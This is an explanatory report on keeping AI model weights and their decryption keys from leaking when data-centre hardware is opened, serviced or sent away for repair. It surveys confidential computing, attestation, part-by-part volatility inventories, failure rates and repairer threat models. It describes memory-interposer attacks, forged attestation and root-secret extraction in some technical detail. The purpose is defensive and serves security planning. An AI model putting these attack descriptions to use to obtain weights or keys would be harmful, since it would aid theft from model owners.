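# Protecting AI model weights on hardware that is serviced and repaired

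## What is being protected and why the hardware must be opened

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. When the computers that hold them break down, people open them, swap parts and send parts away. Protecting the weights means keeping both them and the keys that decrypt them from leaving with a part or a technician. Much of the difficulty comes from doing this while also getting the machine working again.

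Suppose a server runs a company's proprietary model on Nvidia B200 accelerators, the chips that do the model's calculations, and the board that carries them develops a fault. Lenovo's *Remove the B200 GPU complex*, a service guide for such a server, has the technician screw two handles onto the board so that two people can lift it out, one on each side. The handles stay on if the board is going back to the vendor, which is known as a return for repair, or RMA. The board is then packed for shipment to another company, an hour after its memory held the model in readable form.

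Repairs to data centre hardware are routine. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes data centres where hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. NVIDIA lists drives, memory modules, network cards and a security chip among the parts that customers can replace in its DGX B200 server.

### The path of the weights

The weights start out as a file. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that this file takes up terabytes for a frontier model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its day. The owner encrypts the file, so anyone who copies it can't use it without the key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore allows the file to be kept in ordinary cloud storage, with lighter protection than the machine that will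 decrypt it. When the service starts, the server fetches the encrypted file over the network or from its own drive.

The server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, because the chip multiplies them with the user's input, layer after layer, and needs the actual numbers to do so. Methods for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. In an ordinary server, the decrypted weights pass through host memory, the working memory of the main processor, and then cross a link called PCIe to the accelerator. Along this path they are plaintext, which can be read without a key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the host operating system, another customer on the same machine and a person with physical access among the possible readers.

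The weights end up in the accelerator's own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the server copies them there once, at startup, and they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs. Serving software packs them into large unbroken blocks, in the order in which it loads them, because that is fastest. A raw copy of the memory therefore reveals the model's layers and their sizes as well as the weights, so a thief doesn't need the software's own index. Accelerator memory loses its contents after the power goes off, but a drive keeps its data for years, so a decrypted copy left on a drive, perhaps to speed up restarts, is easier to carry away.

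A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the exposure. It is a region of a processor whose memory the machine's operator and operating system cannot read, and running work inside one is called confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia extends this region from the main processor to the accelerator. The weights sit in host memory that the main processor keeps encrypted. To move them, the driver encrypts them again and puts them in a staging area, where other software on the machine can read only ciphertext. The accelerator fetches them from there, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them inside its protected memory. Hopper chips such as the H100 send traffic between accelerators unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell chips, including the B200, encrypt it.

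It is harder to establish whether the weights are encrypted in accelerator memory, which matters to anyone who ships accelerator boards. They are not encrypted on the H100, and accounts of Blackwell conflict. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell encrypts its memory, but at the time no cloud provider offered Blackwell in that mode for testing. Asad and Grunseid also describe the memory as encrypted, but they measured speed and took the security as given. Jain and colleagues write that on both generations access controls protect the memory but the weights inside it remain plaintext, because encrypting them would slow every read too much. NVIDIA's release notes mention encrypted memory traffic on one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the processor package. The B200's memory sits inside the package, so the notes don't establish whether it is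 encrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside study of NVIDIA's design, finds that the company discloses too little for a proper evaluation. An owner planning repairs does best to assume that accelerator memory holds plaintext for as long as it has power.

Jain and colleagues say that most inference, the everyday running of finished models, happens without confidential computing because it adds delays of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. The performance loss may be shrinking. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a vendor in this field, measured a throughput loss of only 1 to 3 per cent on B200 accelerators with well-configured software, compared with 30 to 40 per cent with the software as shipped.

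### Keys, and the machines that may use them

Encryption shrinks the thing that needs guarding from terabytes to a few bytes. Owners usually arrange those bytes in two layers. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. Suppose that the weights fill one terabyte and that the data key D is 256 bits long, which is 32 bytes. The owner stores two items:

- the model file: weights, encrypted under D
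- the wrapped key: D, encrypted under the wrapping key W1

A machine needs W1 to recover D, and D to recover the weights. To retire W1, the owner has a trusted system unwrap D, encrypt it under a new key W2 and delete the old wrapped copy. This re-wrapping changes a few dozen bytes and leaves the terabyte of encrypted weights unchanged.

Avoiding re-encryption saves little time. According to Asad and Grunseid, one processor core can encrypt at most 13.9 gigabytes per second, and at that rate a terabyte takes just over a minute. But re-encrypting the file would also expose the whole model in plaintext on some machine, and the file would then have to be replaced at every site that stores it.

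The wrapping key normally stays in a key service, a remote system that uses the key on a machine's behalf and never releases it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that to decrypt the model, a machine then needs permission to use the key rather than a copy of it. The owner therefore has to be able to recognise the right machine.

Recognizing a device begins with its root of trust, the small block of hardware and code that holds the device's first secret and supports its other security claims. Chip makers often store that secret in fuses, on-chip memory in which each bit can be programmed only once. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell accelerator during manufacture, and no software, firmware or host system can read it afterwards. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a report on its identity, firmware and settings, and a remote checker compares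 the report with a list of approved values. The main processor supplies a similar report on the software it has loaded.

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the protected program sends the key service its attestation report and the wrapped data key. The report includes a fresh public key. If the report passes, the service unwraps the data key D, encrypts it to that public key and sends it back. The host computer relays these messages but can't decrypt D, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE.

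Sealing does a similar job without a network. It encrypts data so that only one device, in one approved state, can decrypt it. Servers often use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip on the motherboard, for this. If someone moves the drive to another computer or alters the firmware, the TPM will not release the key.

Zeroization is the destruction of a stored key so that nobody can recover it. This happens routinely on Nvidia accelerators, where the temporary keys that protect a confidential session are destroyed when the virtual machine closes or the accelerator resets, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain. Zeroizing a key takes a moment and makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, provided that no other copy survives.

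### Why secure binding gets in the way of repair

When a drive's key is sealed to the TPM on the motherboard, a thief who takes only the drive cannot read it. But if the motherboard fails, the TPM is lost with it, and the owner cannot read the drive either. The owner can avoid this by keeping a spare copy of the key or by letting any server of the right model obtain it. Either option makes repair easy, but it also makes a stolen drive easy to read for anyone who gets the spare copy or can set up a server that qualifies.

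NVIDIA's *Trusted Platform Module Replacement* tells technicians replacing the TPM in a DGX B200 to turn off drive encryption first, if it was on. They then shut down the server, remove the motherboard tray and replace the chip, and turn encryption back on as the last step. While the server is open, the data drives therefore lack the encryption that the TPM supports. The first step also works only if the server still runs. If it doesn't, the owner depends on a spare copy of the drive's key, which someone could also steal.

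The larger a protected region is, the more parts it contains that will eventually need replacing inside it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a region that covers an entire rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, including 72 accelerators, 36 main processors and the links between them. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), the company announced this feature together with maintenance that it advertises as "zero downtime".

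### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

Once model weights are stolen, the owner cannot change the thief's copy, which runs on the thief's own machines and needs no further contact with the owner. A stolen password, by contrast, only gives access to a system the owner controls, so the owner can choose a new one and the old one stops working.

A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. Training requires data, expertise and a great deal of computing; RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy requires the model's architecture, which an attacker might infer from the weights, and computing, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The owner's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one, and arguably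 two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Encrypted copies fall in between, because their safety depends on a key the owner may still control. Suppose a thief has a drive holding both the encrypted model file and its key, which is wrapped under W1. While W1 stays inside the key service, the owner can refuse every request to unwrap the file's key, and the thief cannot read the model. If W1 leaks two years later, the thief can decrypt it. Re-wrapping the file's key in the meantime does not help, because it changes only the owner's copy of the wrapped key.

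RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, since terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. That holds for theft over a network, but a drive shipped back for repair bypasses network monitoring.

### Three settings

In the developer's own data centre, the developer chooses the technicians, guards the doors and runs the key service. Tight binding causes the least trouble here, because if a drive becomes unreadable, other copies of the encrypted file exist, and a repaired server can request the data key again. But many developers rent their accelerators. Jain and colleagues note that the cloud provider then owns and operates the physical equipment, so the provider also controls who repairs it.

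The interests diverge further when the hardware is on a customer's premises. Developers have preferred to keep their models behind cloud services, while NVIDIA observes that business customers want to process their data on machines they control. As a compromise, developers ship the model encrypted. Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model's owner sets the conditions for releasing the key. The server's operator keeps the machine running and can switch it off, but never sees the key or the unencrypted weights. The document excludes physical attack from the design's protections, yet whoever opens the machine for repair may work for the customer from whom the developer is hiding the weights.

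Devices in the field, such as vehicles and robots, are even harder to protect. A car may break down where there is no network, and the nearest workshop may have no relationship with the developer. If the car must reach a key service before it can start, it will be stranded. Storing everything needed to decrypt the model on the device avoids this, but then discarded and stolen units contain it too. An attacker can also buy a device and take it apart with no time limit. However, a model small enough for a vehicle may be worth less to a thief than a frontier model, so it may justify less spending on protection.

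How much protection an owner needs depends on the attacker. The most widely used scale comes from RAND, whose 2024 framework defines five security levels (SL). A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 most professional attackers looking for easy targets. SL3 adds criminal syndicates and is the first level to cover insiders, such as dishonest employees. SL4 covers most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and calls for confidential computing where it is available. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities; RAND considered it out of reach in 2024. Among other things, SL5 requires an irrecoverable key policy, which rules out any backup way to recover a lost key. An owner who adopts this policy accepts that some hardware failures will make data permanently unreadable.

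## Listing what each replaceable part holds

In *HardwareDx*, Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) count more than 100 replaceable parts in each of Google's AI machines. An owner who wants to keep a model from leaving with a removed part needs an inventory that records whether each part can hold weights, keys, credentials or logs, and whether these survive when the power goes off.

The inventory has to cover healthy parts as well as the ones likely to break, because diagnoses are sometimes wrong and a healthy drive sent away by mistake is the easiest kind to read. At Google, monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline and tests it for many hours, then a technician repairs it and the tests start again. Often the technician only pulls a part out and plugs it back in. The AI system that Wen and colleagues built to find faulty parts has a precision above 95 per cent, so up to one in twenty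 of the parts it flags may be healthy. The hand-written rules it replaced were less accurate.

### Reading a statement of volatility

The usual starting point is a statement of volatility, a vendor's list of the memory in a machine. Volatile memory loses its contents without power, and non-volatile memory keeps them. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server sold with Nvidia A100 accelerators, dates from 2021 and runs to several dozen entries. These six matter most here:

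| Component | Size | Keeps data without power? | Purpose | Can software write to it in normal operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | up to 256 GB per module | no | working memory | yes |
| Management controller flash | 8 GB | yes | firmware, diagnostics, drivers | no |
| Backup flash on the RAID card | 8 GB | yes | cached data during a power loss | no |
| TPM | 128 bytes | yes | encryption keys | yes |
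| Flash in the front panel | 4 MB | yes | service tag, copy of event logs | no |
| Internal USB key | varies | yes | general storage | yes |

A part's storage capacity shows whether it could hold the weights. A terabyte of weights doesn't fit in 8 GB of flash, although a model made for a vehicle might. A small capacity doesn't rule out keys, since even the 256-byte chip that identifies the drive backplane (the board the drives plug into) has room for eight data keys.

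A memory marked "No" in the last column can still hold data that programs save. The RAID card, which manages the drives, has 4 GB of fast memory through which data passes on its way to disk. If the power fails, the card copies that memory into its backup flash. Dell answers "No" for both memories, presumably because programs cannot address them directly. If the server encrypts data before it reaches the card, the flash holds only ciphertext. Otherwise, whoever takes the card away could also get a decrypted model file that the server was writing when the power failed.

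The largest gaps in Dell's statement are the configurable options not soldered to the motherboard, for which it refers customers to separate documents. It therefore covers the drive backplane but not the drives, and it has no entry for the accelerators. It also seems to contain at least one error, a swap of the memory types in two entries for a logic chip. An owner needs the statement for the exact model, the separate documents for every installed option, and a vendor contact who can answer questions.

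Other vendors use other formats. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility* (2023) for a server it makes for Nutanix has a column for user data and another for how to clear each memory. The processor's entry calls for removing both mains power and the battery for five minutes, so unplugging the server is not enough. NVIDIA (2025) also gives clearing steps in its certificate for Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots, and warns of their consequences. Erasing the module's 64 MB of boot flash stops it from starting until someone reinstalls the software, and clearing its 256-byte identification chip prevents the normal reinstallation. The certificate has no entry for fuses, so owners cannot use it to find out which device secrets stay in the module permanently.

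### Filling in the missing entries

Whether a drive holds a copy of the model depends on the software. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two research clusters at Meta where jobs save checkpoints, which are copies of a model in training, to shared network storage. A server there can lose its own drives without losing the model. But a server may also keep a local copy, and its operating system may write parts of memory to disk when it runs short of memory or crashes. The DGX B200 has separate boot and data drives, and the service manual (NVIDIA, 2025) calls the data drives "cache drives". The inventory should list both kinds, since keys and logs often end up on the boot drive.

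Host memory can hold keys as well as weights. Accelerator memory also holds the cached intermediate results of users' requests, as Guo and Tomlinson describe. A terabyte model spread evenly over eight accelerators puts 125 GB in each, so one accelerator holds only an eighth of the model, while the board that carries all eight holds a full copy. The accelerator's fuses permanently hold its signing key. The key doesn't decrypt the model by itself, but a returned accelerator could still pass as part of the owner's fleet, depending on the owner's records.

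The management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators monitor and restart a server remotely. Dell's entry for its flash lists firmware, diagnostics and drivers, but not the administrator accounts and network settings that the controller must also store somewhere. An owner should assume that these accounts and settings leave with the board, including any password shared across the fleet.

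The DGX B200 manual covers replacing both ConnectX-7 network cards, which have their own firmware, and BlueField-3 network cards, which are nearly complete computers with their own processor, memory and operating system. A BlueField card can therefore hold the credentials for whatever storage or network services it handles. If it decrypts traffic, it also holds the decryption keys.

Firmware flash contains the code that starts each component. Weights would not normally be stored there, but settings, certificates or passwords may be. Dell marks the flash of the built-in network chip, and even the controllers in the power supplies, as writable by software in normal operation. An intruder who already controls the server might hide a stolen key in one of these parts and collect it when the part is thrown away. The inventory should therefore record what software can write to each part, as well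 as what the vendor intended it to hold.

### Data left in memory after power-off

Halderman and colleagues showed in *Lest We Remember* (2008) that ordinary computer memory chips keep their contents for seconds or longer after losing power, and that cold slows the decay. Dell's definition of volatile memory, which says that data is lost "immediately" when the power goes, is therefore wrong for these chips. At about −50 °C, which the team reached without special equipment, fewer than 1 per cent of the bits had decayed after ten minutes. The team used this effect to recover disk encryption keys, in what became known as a cold boot attack. The attack needed physical access to a machine that was running or had only just stopped.

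Later processors scramble data on its way to memory, mainly to keep the electrical signals clean. In *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot*, Yitbarek and colleagues (2017) still recovered encryption keys from DDR4 memory scrambled by Intel's Skylake processors, so scrambling is no substitute for memory encryption with a proper key.

Neither study tested DDR5 or high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory inside the package of a data centre accelerator, so their results don't show how long a removed accelerator retains a model's weights. A thief can't unplug HBM and move it to another computer, as they could with an ordinary memory module. This makes an attack harder, but the data may still be there.

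NVIDIA's documents suggest different answers about whether memory keeps data without power. The certificate for Jetson Thor lists "Power off" as the way to clear its 128 GB of memory, which is a different type from HBM. But NVIDIA's *Media Retention Services* (2023) describes two paid services that let owners of DGX A100 and H100 systems keep failed parts instead of returning them, because sensitive data may remain "within their system memory". One service covers only solid-state drives, and the other covers all components. The datasheet is weak evidence about HBM, since it contains no measurements and may use "memory" loosely to include drives. It does show that an owner can negotiate to keep a failed accelerator if the system has an active support contract and the distributor agrees.

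In an ordinary repair, the memory is warm and the technician takes several minutes to reach it, so little data is likely to remain in a standard module. A technician who wants the data can work faster and cool the chips. The owner's best protection is to control the time between shutdown and removal, and to have someone other than the technician confirm that the power was off.

### How often parts fail

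*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent breakdown of training interruptions by cause. On a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs, Meta saw 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and classified 678 of them. At that rate, with eight GPUs in each server, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. HBM caused the most, with 155, followed by devices on the PCIe link, with 122. Faulty GPU computation caused 50, network switches and cables 36, solid-state drives 30, and host memory only two.

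Meta's earlier experience with Llama 3 fits this pattern. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites 72 interruptions from uncorrectable HBM errors during a 54-day run on 16,384 H100s. That is about 240 a year per 1,000 eight-GPU servers, compared with about 190 in the newer data.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. It covers 855 days, ending in May 2024, on Delta, a research computer with 1,168 GPUs, and reports that GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. But its main results come from older A40 and A100 chips, and Delta's H100s were still lightly used. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100. Meta's figures are therefore the better guide for a fleet of recent accelerators under heavy load.

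Not every interruption leads to a replacement. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. On Delta, a GPU can swap a failing row of memory for a spare one, and engineers replace the GPU only if this fails repeatedly. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) adds that operators sometimes take a server out of use because it is slow or as a precaution. An inventory therefore needs a record of parts swapped. Meta keeps one, the hardware-swap rate mentioned in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), and other owners should do the same.

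### A year with 1,000 servers

Take 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each. At Meta's rate they suffer 2.3 × 365, or about 840, interruptions a year. Multiplying by each component's share gives:

- accelerators, including their memory: 214 of 678 interruptions, or 265 a year
- PCIe devices: 122 of 678, or 151 a year
- drives: 30 of 678, or 37 a year
- network switches and cables: 36 of 678, or 45 a year
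- host memory: 2 of 678, or about 2 a year

These add up to 500 replacements if every interruption leads to a replaced part. The total is 100 if only one in five does, which is roughly the ratio of servers to interruptions in the corrupted-calculation cases. That lower share is an assumption, and an owner with repair records could use the actual share instead.

Other fleets suggest that the range is reasonable. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of the failures need repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of servers, they would mean 240 to 600 failures a year here. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that 0.057 per cent of links between servers and switches fail each month at Alibaba. With eight links per server, that would mean 55 link failures a year here, close to the 45 above. But the true number could be much higher. Salpekar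 and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate used here.

About 455 of the 500 parts could hold weights or keys, or 91 of the 100 in the lower case. The rest are switches and cables. Most of the 455 are accelerators, whose lasting secret is the signing key in their fuses. Only the drives could still contain a readable model weeks later. There are at most 37 of them, plus an unknown share of the 151 PCIe devices, because Meta describes failures of both drives and GPUs in that category. Some of those drives had a firmware bug that left them in read-only mode, so a technician could no longer overwrite the data but might still be able to read it.

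When a vendor puts several accelerators on one board, a single fault can send away more than the failed part. If technicians replace a whole board of eight whenever one accelerator fails, they send away 2,120 accelerators for 265 faults, and most of those accelerators still work.

The table below combines the inventory with the estimate. The low end of each range is based on one replacement per five interruptions, and the high end on one per interruption. Parts marked "no figure" have no separate category in Meta's breakdown. They include network cards, although *From Detection to Recovery* reports that network cards the operating system no longer recognises account for 5.7 per cent of failures in ByteDance's clusters.

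| Part | What it can hold | After the power goes off | Replacements a year per 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | weights, keys, credentials, logs | keeps everything | 7–37 |
| Accelerator | weights and user data in memory; signing key in fuses | memory fades, over a time not established for HBM; fuses are permanent | 53–265 |
| PCIe device (drive or accelerator) | as for the two rows above | as for the two rows above | 30–151 |
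| Host memory module | weights, keys | fades within seconds or minutes, more slowly when cold | 0–2 |
| RAID card | data on its way to the drives | backup flash keeps it | no figure |
| TPM | keys, including those that unlock drives | keeps them | no figure |
| Management controller | credentials, settings, logs | keeps them | no figure |
| Network card | firmware; on some cards, credentials and keys | flash keeps its contents | no figure |
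| Firmware flash | boot code, settings, sometimes passwords | keeps them | no figure |
| Network switch or cable | no weights; a switch holds settings and credentials | switch keeps its settings | 9–45 |

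## Deciding which repairers and attackers to plan for

The inventory shows what each part could expose. How much someone can take depends on who has the part, for how long, with what tools, and whether the hardware comes back. If a drive leaves for good, the owner only has to worry about what is on it, but a server that returns to service after a stranger has opened it could also leak every secret it receives from then on.

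### Six cases

In a data centre, the usual repairer is a technician who works with hand tools for a few minutes to an hour while an escort from the site stands nearby. The server is off, so the technician can reach only what the removed part keeps without power, such as a drive's contents or the keys in a TPM. The server returns to service the same day. The escort can make sure that nobody takes a drive, but would struggle to spot a management board with altered firmware because it looks the same as a genuine one.

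A dishonest insider on the site's staff has more time, and can come back night after night and pick a moment when nobody else is around. The insider can reach servers while they run, which puts the plaintext weights and any spare copies of keys within reach. If the same person administers the servers, they have both physical access and control of the operating system. The server stays in service during the attack, or goes offline for a few minutes in what looks like routine maintenance.

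At a vendor's repair depot, a part may spend weeks among engineers who have test benches and diagnostic firmware, with nobody watching on the owner's behalf. Accelerator memory has probably lost its contents by then, but the engineers can read whatever flash keeps, and they can power the part up again. The owner already trusts the chip's maker to some degree. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that anyone who relies on AMD's confidential computing trusts AMD's manufacturing and its care of the root keys. But the depot may belong to the server's maker or to a contractor, whose staff the owner has no such reason to trust. The vendor may return the repaired part to the same owner or sell it to someone else, so an owner may also receive a part that a stranger used before.

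A thief with one part, perhaps a courier or a buyer of discarded equipment, has unlimited time but only that part. A stolen drive gives the thief the encrypted model file, and the model itself if the key is on the same drive. A stolen accelerator reveals no weights once its memory has faded, but it can still identify itself as one of the owner's. The part doesn't return to service, so the thief can't plant anything.

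A customer who owns the machine can open it at any time, keep it for years and buy a second one to practise on. The model's developer can't send someone to supervise. The customer can reach everything inside, including the weights while the machine runs, and after each repair the machine goes back into service under the customer's control. Anyone the customer hires to repair it has much the same opportunity.

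A state that intercepts shipments can take hardware to a laboratory and send it on after a delay that looks like slow freight. If the hardware is on its way to a depot, the state can access whatever the depot could. A new server contains no weights yet, so the state would intercept it to alter it before it goes into service. A state laboratory may also be able to open a chip's package and probe the circuits inside, which few other attackers could do.

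### What is known about repairers

There is little public evidence about the people who repair AI servers, so owners have to reason from related trades. In late 2021, for the paper *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry*, Jason Ceci, Jonah Stegman and Hassan Khan of the University of Guelph took laptops with a simple fault, a disabled sound driver, to 16 repair shops in Ontario, Canada. The laptops held the documents, photographs and browsing history of invented owners, along with software that secretly recorded what the technicians did. Two shops made the repair in front of the researchers, and the records from two other visits were unusable. At six of the remaining 12 shops, technicians looked at personal files, and at two of those six they also copied files to another device. Some technicians tried to delete traces of what they had done.

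With only twelve shops in the sample, the true share of shops where technicians look at files could be between about 21 and 79 per cent, and the share where they copy files between 2 and 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence intervals), even if the shops were typical. The study shows that some repairers look when they think nobody will know. It is weak evidence about weight theft, because a curious technician can easily open a photograph, whereas stealing a model means recognising it, copying up to a terabyte and probably getting past encryption.

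People outside the vendor's control can diagnose and fix accelerator boards in volume. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China were repairing Nvidia accelerators, mainly A100s and H100s, which US export rules bar Nvidia from selling there. One company in Shenzhen said it repaired up to 500 a month and had a room for 256 servers where it tested them. Reuters did not report anyone recovering weights from an accelerator or extracting the signing key from its fuses, which take different skills from repairing a board.

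Neither source gives a rate of dishonesty that an owner could use, but a rough calculation shows why even a low rate matters. The estimate for 1,000 servers was that 91 to 455 parts that could hold weights or keys leave each year, or 273 to 1,365 over three years. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody tries to copy the contents of a removed part, the chance of at least one attempt in three years is 24 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁷³) at the low end and 74 per cent (1 − 0.999¹³⁶⁵) at the high end. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and attempts would cluster because the same technician handles many parts. Still, an owner with a large fleet should expect vetting to fail at some point, and should plan so that the failure does little damage.

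### Attacks through the memory slots

In 2025 two research projects, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, used cheap hardware to defeat confidential computing, which is designed to protect data from whoever runs the machine and so should also protect weights from whoever repairs it. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks largely to one weakness in current server processors, which always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext while the encryption key stays the same.

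Battering RAM is the cheaper of the two. KU Leuven, which developed it with the University of Birmingham, says the interposer costs under 50 euros. The attacker needs only limited physical access to the motherboard, which KU Leuven says could come through data centre maintenance staff. According to Intel, the attack gives unrestricted access to memory that SGX, one of its TEEs, should protect, and an attacker can use it to target attestation keys. It also works against SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting whole virtual machines. The affected Intel processors are third-generation Xeons with DDR4, an older type of memory.

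KU Leuven's team says the attack leaves no trace, and SecurityWeek reports that the interposer can stay inactive to avoid detection. A server could therefore pass its tests after a repair with an interposer still inside. Salpekar and colleagues found that host memory faults seldom interrupt training, so memory replacements are probably rare enough that a site could inspect the slots after each one.

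The TEE.fail attack works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand supplies, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues tested fifth-generation Intel Xeons, which NVIDIA uses in the DGX B200, and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) adds fourth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

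This attack also requires control of the server's operating system. An escorted technician would not normally have that, but a dishonest administrator or a customer who owns the machine would. The attack takes three minutes according to a press report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 minutes according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Neither figure can include building the equipment. Either length of time would fit into a repair visit, although the setup includes a logic analyser, a bench instrument that an escort would probably notice.

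On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues obtained an attestation key from a processor that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, and could use it to sign false reports for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running a language model interface with no protection. To do this, they presented the report of a genuine accelerator in a different computer, without extracting anything from the accelerator. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine, even though AMD had added a feature that hides the ciphertext from the host's software.

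Neither project set out to steal model weights, but in the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the data key passes through the same kind of protected memory. A thief who already has the encrypted model file needs only that 32-byte key to decrypt it.

Intel weakened SGX's encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte of memory, which is roughly what a frontier model needs. Earlier versions, made for personal computers, had stronger encryption but protected no more than 512 MB. Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption hardware in existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

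### A root secret taken by software alone

Escorts and locked doors don't stop an attack that needs no physical access. In May 2026, AMD and two researchers disclosed a software-only attack that extracts the root secret of EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Earlier researchers had obtained the same secret by disturbing the chip's power supply, which usually requires opening the server.

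Shen and Qin assume an attacker who has full control of the host and can replace the firmware in its boot flash, for example through the management controller. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand such an attacker. A depot has this much control over any complete server it receives, and so does a customer who owns one. An outsider who steals an administrator's password may have it too.

The root secret matters because of how AMD derives its signing keys. Each firmware version has its own key, so that breaking an old version doesn't compromise the new ones. In simplified form, the processor starts from the root secret, S₂₅₅, and repeatedly applies a one-way function H:

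- S₂₅₄ = H(S₂₅₅)
- S₂₅₃ = H(S₂₅₄), and so on down to the installed version

Suppose version 8 is current and receives S₈, from which anyone can calculate S₇ but not S₉. An attacker who breaks version 3 can sign reports only as version 3 or older, so a key service that requires version 8 will reject them. An attacker who has S₂₅₅ can sign as any version, including versions AMD has not released yet.

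AMD and the researchers disagree about how serious this two-stage attack is. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) states that the company mitigated the first stage in 2021 and that this stage is impossible on firmware released since. Shen and Qin reply that Milan's permanent boot code still accepts the older firmware, so an attacker can reinstall it. The chain of keys was supposed to make such a downgrade useless, but the second stage defeats that protection by reaching the root secret. When Shen and Qin reported the second stage, AMD answered that its internal expert saw no need to act because the attack depends on the first.

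For repairs, the researchers have the better argument, because whoever holds the machine can choose its firmware. They demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, and the later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors add a check that blocks the flaw behind the first stage. An owner who still runs Milan servers should not release a data key based only on those servers' attestation reports.

### Why one extracted key matters elsewhere

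Attestation keys are valuable to a thief because the key service checks only a signed report, not the machine itself. A thief with a genuine processor's signing key can write a report that lists all the approved settings, insert their own public key and receive the data key on an ordinary computer. They can do this without going near the owner's servers or tampering with them.

If the key service accepts any genuine processor of the right model, an attacker doesn't need one of the owner's machines and can extract a signing key from a server bought second-hand. Checking that the machine is a known one in a known place prevents this, but it doesn't help if the key came from a processor the owner recognises, perhaps one that spent a week at a repair depot. On Milan processors the secret behind the key is stored in fuses, so the owner can't replace it and can only stop trusting the processor.

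An attack does more damage when many machines share a secret. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network that runs private contracts and gives the same master key to all the machines that validate them. They extracted a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which gave them access to the whole network's confidential data. A developer who gives every customer's server the same wrapping key runs the same risk, because the model's security then depends on the least careful customer.

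### What the vendors leave out

Intel and AMD both said their products were never meant to stop the interposer attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) announces no mitigations. It credits the Battering RAM researchers and was published on the day Intel and AMD were due to respond to that attack. AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), also announces no mitigations. Intel did not plan to list Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and said that TEE.fail did not change its position. It recommends a memory integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but makes no such recommendation for TEE.fail.

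The vendors sometimes address problems that the exclusion covers. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from late 2025 for a problem that the company places outside its threat model. Asad and colleagues, who work for a confidential computing company, note that AMD's current firmware checks for one form of memory tampering at startup and reports the result in attestation. They defend the exclusion but see this check as gradually narrowing it.

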